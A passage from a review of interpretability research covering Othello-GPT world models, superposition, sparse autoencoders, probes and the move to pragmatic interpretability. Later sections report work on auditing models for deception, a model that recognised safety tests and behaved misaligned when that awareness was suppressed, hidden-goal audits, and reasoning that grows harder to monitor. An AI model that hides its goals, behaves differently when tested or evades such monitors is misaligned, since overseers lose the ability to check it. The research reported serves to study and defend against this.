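They also show that "heuristics" and "world model" do not really conflict here, since the network uses the local rules to compute the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, a paper from May 2026, comes closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about. Ordinary linear probes treat "mine on C4" and "mine on D4" as unrelated facts, like the speaker with 100 separate sentences. The paper instead looks for representations of squares and of colours that combine to give the probes' directions, and finds structure that those directions share.

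### Tests that don't look inside

Evans's other test was how a speaker copes with something new. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) start by observing that predicting legal moves can be far too easy a test. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, a move is legal if the column has room. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

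They therefore test longer continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and different ones after sequences that lead to different positions. Transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan did badly on this test, although nearly all their turns were legal and probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Even the best of them scored only 0.50 out of 1 for allowing the same continuations from the same position. As a result, when random legal turns replaced 1% of the turns chosen by a model trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

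Othello-GPT did much better. The version Nanda studied, which was trained on random games, passed both tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours. A version that Li and colleagues trained on about 110,000 championship games failed both tests and broke down as soon as it was forced into a detour. There were far more random games, and they covered many more kinds of position, so an accurate model of the board was probably both easier to learn and more useful.

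A later test, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. The researchers gave each Othello board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few examples, and checked how they labelled the rest. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and one without that training scored 0.708. Networks also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. The paper concludes that they recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves but don't use the full board when learning new tasks.

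This is consistent with the probe results. The activations can represent the board, and that representation can drive the choice of moves, even if further training doesn't build on it. The activations also encode other information, such as which discs the last move flipped, and this can differ between two games that reach the same board. But the result does limit what "world model" can mean here. Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board for the task it was trained on, and there is little sign that similar networks can use theirs for other tasks.

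### From Othello to language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work. Their study shows that the result doesn't depend on one architecture, but it still tested only Othello. Researchers have found similar representations in networks trained on chess, and *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends the approach to poker, where players can't see all the cards.

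In his post, Nanda took Othello-GPT as proof that a network trained only to predict the next token can form a world model, but he treated whether language models do so in practice as a separate question. Othello is an unusually good case because the task requires only one fairly simple world model. Even so, the board seems to take up 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, two for each square. A language model has many other uses for that space, and Nanda expected it to build a world model only when this improves its predictions enough to justify the space.

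A model can often use simpler tricks instead of a world model. To name a legal chess move, for instance, it can look up where a piece last moved to, without representing the whole board. A language model may also have a world model as one circuit among many, so a prompt that triggers a different circuit could make it seem to have none. At the time, people were excited that Microsoft's Bing Chat could play legal chess moves, and Nanda said he was agnostic about whether it had a real model of the board.

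## How far Nanda thought large models could be understood

The networks for addition and Othello were tiny, but Nanda was also optimistic about understanding models that people actually use. On The Inside View, Trazzi passed on a listener's question about how far interpretability could go with current transformers, and Nanda guessed "pretty far". He thought researchers could, in theory, answer most reasonable questions about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, such as why it did any given thing or whether it was capable of some behaviour. He said researchers' own lack of skill held them back much more than anything inherently unreadable in the models.

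This claim is about what is possible in theory and gives no date, and "most reasonable questions" is far less than every computation in the model. Nanda also gave the claim an upper limit, because models might use concepts that people have never thought of. He expected this to matter little up to about human level, since most of what models do isn't conceptually hard. But he expected to be "kind of screwed" if a model had worked out the equivalent of 22nd-century quantum mechanics.

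He was much less sure that researchers would succeed in practice. He told Trazzi that they might "just completely fail" and asked people not to count on their success. He argued that it was worth trying because hardly anyone had, and because it would be embarrassing if AI killed everyone when people could have looked inside and seen it coming. His best evidence was the modular addition network, which he called a proof of concept that the ambitious agenda was "even remotely possible". The description of his Machine Learning Street Talk interview also cites this network as a reason for his optimism, and includes his warnings to start small and not to assume that theory matches reality.

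That second warning also applied to researchers' own hypotheses. Nanda thought they should be able to come up with four in five minutes and still expect them to be wrong. He said his biggest insights had mostly come from poking around in systems that confused him.

### Superposition

Nanda called superposition, then the leading explanation for why one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, "probably the big open problem in the field". To explain a network, researchers first have to divide it into parts, and neurons are the obvious choice. In image models, a neuron often stood for one thing, such as a car wheel. In language models, a single neuron might respond to Barack Obama, to list variables in Python code and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

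Models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, and any particular fact is rarely relevant. A neuron reserved for Yudkowsky would almost always be inactive. Nanda suggested that 50 neurons might respond to Yudkowsky instead, each of which also responds to 100 other people, with a different 100 for each neuron. Whenever one of these neurons is active, it adds a little to the residual stream in the direction of each person it responds to. When Yudkowsky comes up, the contributions of all 50 neurons to his direction add up, while their other contributions are spread across many directions.

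High-dimensional spaces make this easier. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. But if the directions are allowed to overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.1 instead of 0, the number that can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The price is interference, which is worst when two overlapping features occur together. In the simplest case, features A and B share a single number *s*, to which A adds 1 and from which B subtracts 1. The next layer reads A as max(0, *s*) and B as max(0, −*s*). If only one feature is present, both readings are right. If both are present, they cancel and the model misses both. Suppose that each occurs independently with probability *p* = 0.01:

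- Both occur with probability *p*² = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time.
- Exactly one occurs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 2*p*² = 0.0198, or 1.98% of the time.

Sharing therefore fails on one input in 10,000. If the model kept the number for A alone, it would miss B whenever B occurred, which is one input in 100. With common features sharing is less attractive, since at *p* = 0.5 both occur on a quarter of inputs. (On air, Nanda gave 2*p* − *p*² for "exactly one", which is the probability of at least one. His argument survives the slip, because *p*² still shrinks much faster than *p*.)

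He took this point from Anthropic's paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. He said the researchers made a small network squeeze 20 features through five dimensions and then recover them. The network used superposition more when the features were rarer, and it sometimes arranged them in neat triangles and tetrahedra. Trazzi objected that the evidence came mostly from toy models with a few layers. "Much toyer than that," Nanda answered, since the network was little more than one linear map down and another back up. He would have bet that most of the neat shapes don't occur in real models, though he thought the effect of rarity did carry over. He thought the paper lost a lot by working with toy models, but he had also expected the whole approach to fail and admitted he had been wrong.

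As evidence of superposition in real language models, Nanda pointed to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a paper led by his mentee Wes Gurnee. It found neurons that detect phrases such as "social security" and "blood pressure". A single token can't complete both phrases, so the two features are never present at once and one neuron can represent both without interference. Nanda found it "kind of embarrassing" that this was basically the first real case study of superposition in language models. Superposition, the obstacle he ranked first, was thus partly a conjecture, and in 2026 some researchers came to doubt it.

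### Looking inside for deception

Of the safety uses of interpretability, Nanda was most excited about auditing models for deception. A model might do the right thing because it is aligned, or only because it has learned to tell people what they want to hear. If the second kind of model is capable enough, it has a reason to behave exactly like the first, and the two then differ only in their internal algorithms. Nanda expected that interpreting a system would eventually be the only way to tell whether it was aligned.

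He mentioned more modest uses too, such as helping human raters check whether a model did the right thing for the right reasons, or showing policymakers a model that looks aligned but isn't. He granted that many of these don't require full understanding, and that someone who cared mainly about one of them might well choose a different kind of research. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further, disagreeing with most of a list of 20 such uses that Nanda had written and arguing that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, particularly about deception, is probably better done without it.

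Trazzi compared Nanda's approach with that of Collin Burns, an earlier guest. Burns's method, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a linear probe without labels for which statements are true. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers, in the hope that this direction tracks what the model treats as true. Such a probe might then detect when a model is lying. Nanda put this method in a different category from his own work. He called it easy, efficient and "better than nothing", and said it would be embarrassing if it worked and nobody had tried it. But nobody had a detailed account of what the probe was tracking. Mechanistic interpretability, which he called "big if true", aimed to provide one. He said he didn't mean the comparison as a value judgement.

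According to the description of the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Nanda argued that models can probably have goals, judging by signs such as carrying out long-term plans towards some objective. Nobody knows how to build a model with a specific goal, so any goals would be learned or emergent. He opposed confident claims about existential risk in either direction because people don't understand models well enough to make them. He saw possible dangers in misuse, unwanted emergent properties and imperfect alignment. He preferred empirical work to "philosophizing" about definitions of intelligence, and wanted researchers to have standards for deciding that a system is "safe" before they deploy it. Auditing a model's internals could be part of such a standard if the audit were reliable, but Nanda later came to doubt that it would be.

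### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

After the 2023 interviews, much of the field bet on sparse autoencoders as a way to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns each of a model's activation vectors into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the vector from them. It is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while using few latents at once, so nearly all of them are zero on any given input. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one understandable feature, giving them the parts they had failed to find in neurons.

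Nanda's team at DeepMind put a lot of resources into sparse autoencoders. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, reports that autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models alone took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as GPT-3. In December 2024, Nanda returned to Machine Learning Street Talk for an interview about sparse autoencoders that ran for three hours and 42 minutes. A year later, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving how well autoencoders rebuilt activations without finding out whether this made them useful.

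Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Nanda, then tried them on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests from Gemma 2's activations, and published the results in 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and harmless requests that only looked harmful, such as repeating an alarming text in capitals. The team expected that probes using only a few latents would work better on the new prompts, because they would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

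Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations did best on the new prompts, scoring 0.999, where 1 would mean that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than those trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the further training, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the relevant information.

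Smith and colleagues did find a flaw in their training data by examining the latents. One of the latents that best separated the data detected question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the flaw, which probably helped the linear probe too. They also pointed out that harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't isolate it.

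One task alone would not have changed the team's plans, but other researchers were getting similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how its researchers, who wanted the autoencoders to win, repeatedly saw promising gains disappear once they found a strong, simple method for comparison. DeepMind's team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. A 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is in one respect more damaging because it used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Researchers had been improving how accurately autoencoders reconstructed data, but accurate reconstruction was a poor sign that an autoencoder had found the right features.

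Sparse autoencoders work better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this explains why the method has produced both good and bad results, and Nanda drew the same distinction. In an experiment by Sam Marks and others at Anthropic, several teams competed to discover a goal that the experimenters had hidden in a model, and a team using sparse autoencoders won. The task resembles the audit for deception that Nanda had described to Trazzi. But the teams also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search of that dataset. Nanda's team later said it was "highly unclear" that these solutions would work on a real case.

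### From full understanding to useful understanding

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post from May 2025, Nanda rejected the safety argument he had given Trazzi and said that he used to believe it. The argument is appealing because a deceptive model can easily fake its behaviour, but its internal processes would be much harder to fake. Nanda was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. He objected that people were judging behavioural tests strictly and interpretability leniently. Superposition and the errors of the best tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything.

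He thought neither approach would provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning safeguards with perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He wanted to combine many imperfect defences, and interpretability was probably not his first choice for the earliest very powerful systems. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, seemed easier. He was "not that confident" in his forecast about all future research, and it excluded breakthroughs by AI systems doing the research themselves.

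Two months later he told 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He had previously seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, but now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He said no field could guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive, any more than one could guarantee that a particular human would never betray you.

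He had also become "a big convert to probes", the kind of tool he had called "better than nothing" in 2023. The harmful-prompt experiment had shown that a jailbroken model often still represents the request as harmful, even while it helps. A probe can detect this, and it takes so little compute that it can run every time anyone uses the model. The probe may be detecting one concept or a mixture of many. Nanda played down the near-perfect score, since people hadn't yet had much chance to fool such probes.

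The team made the change official on 1 December 2025, when Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They gave up on complete reverse engineering and proposed to choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest methods first, and check their progress on measurable tasks. Progress toward complete reverse engineering had disappointed them. Autoencoders' errors showed no sign of going away, and networks partly compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Newer models also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is far more to explain.

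In 2023 Nanda told Trazzi that machine learning's focus on benchmarks and making a number go up was "fundamentally the wrong mindset" for interpretability. The new post says its tasks are not "boring benchmarks", and some do test understanding, such as finding a model's hidden goal. Even so, relying on them is a substantial reversal. The post responds to the objection that the team is just giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes".

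Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests but had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and his colleagues noted that the subtraction itself might have made the model behave worse, but thought this unlikely. They concluded that a crude method and very partial understanding could repair a broken safety test.

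*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard selects the wrong research. It argues that interpretability takes substantial resources that simpler methods don't need, so requiring it to beat them on the same tasks favors research that wins those comparisons over research that produces understanding. A commenter on the original post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda's team conceded that undirected science might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and some members wanted more of it, but the team argued that the field already had plenty of people doing it.

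### The case for ambition in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully but now favoured work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This weakens the method Nanda had preferred to interpretability in May 2025 and makes his older argument for looking inside models more pressing, though it doesn't make full understanding any easier.

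The most optimistic recent case for full understanding is Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that networks are less tangled than Nanda and others believed. It returns to InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. With later architectural improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this is typical, researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder to untangle a network, and can study its neurons directly with the help of large numbers of AI agents. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but also writes that people can now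 understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters.

Two studies from November 2026 support part of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. One responds to Colorado, for example, and occasionally to tornadoes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look like a typical case of polysemanticity.

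Shone and Dunlap's main result was that neurons added unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They should do this constantly if, as in Nanda's example of the 50 neurons, each one pushes towards 100 unrelated people whenever it is active. Facts were still spread over many neurons, as Nanda had thought, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

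If this holds up across models, superposition was a smaller obstacle than Nanda believed in 2023, and the field may have spent years on autoencoders it didn't need. Readable neurons would still be only parts of an explanation. To explain why a model did something during a long task, researchers would have to trace the interactions among many neurons over thousands of tokens, each generated partly at random.
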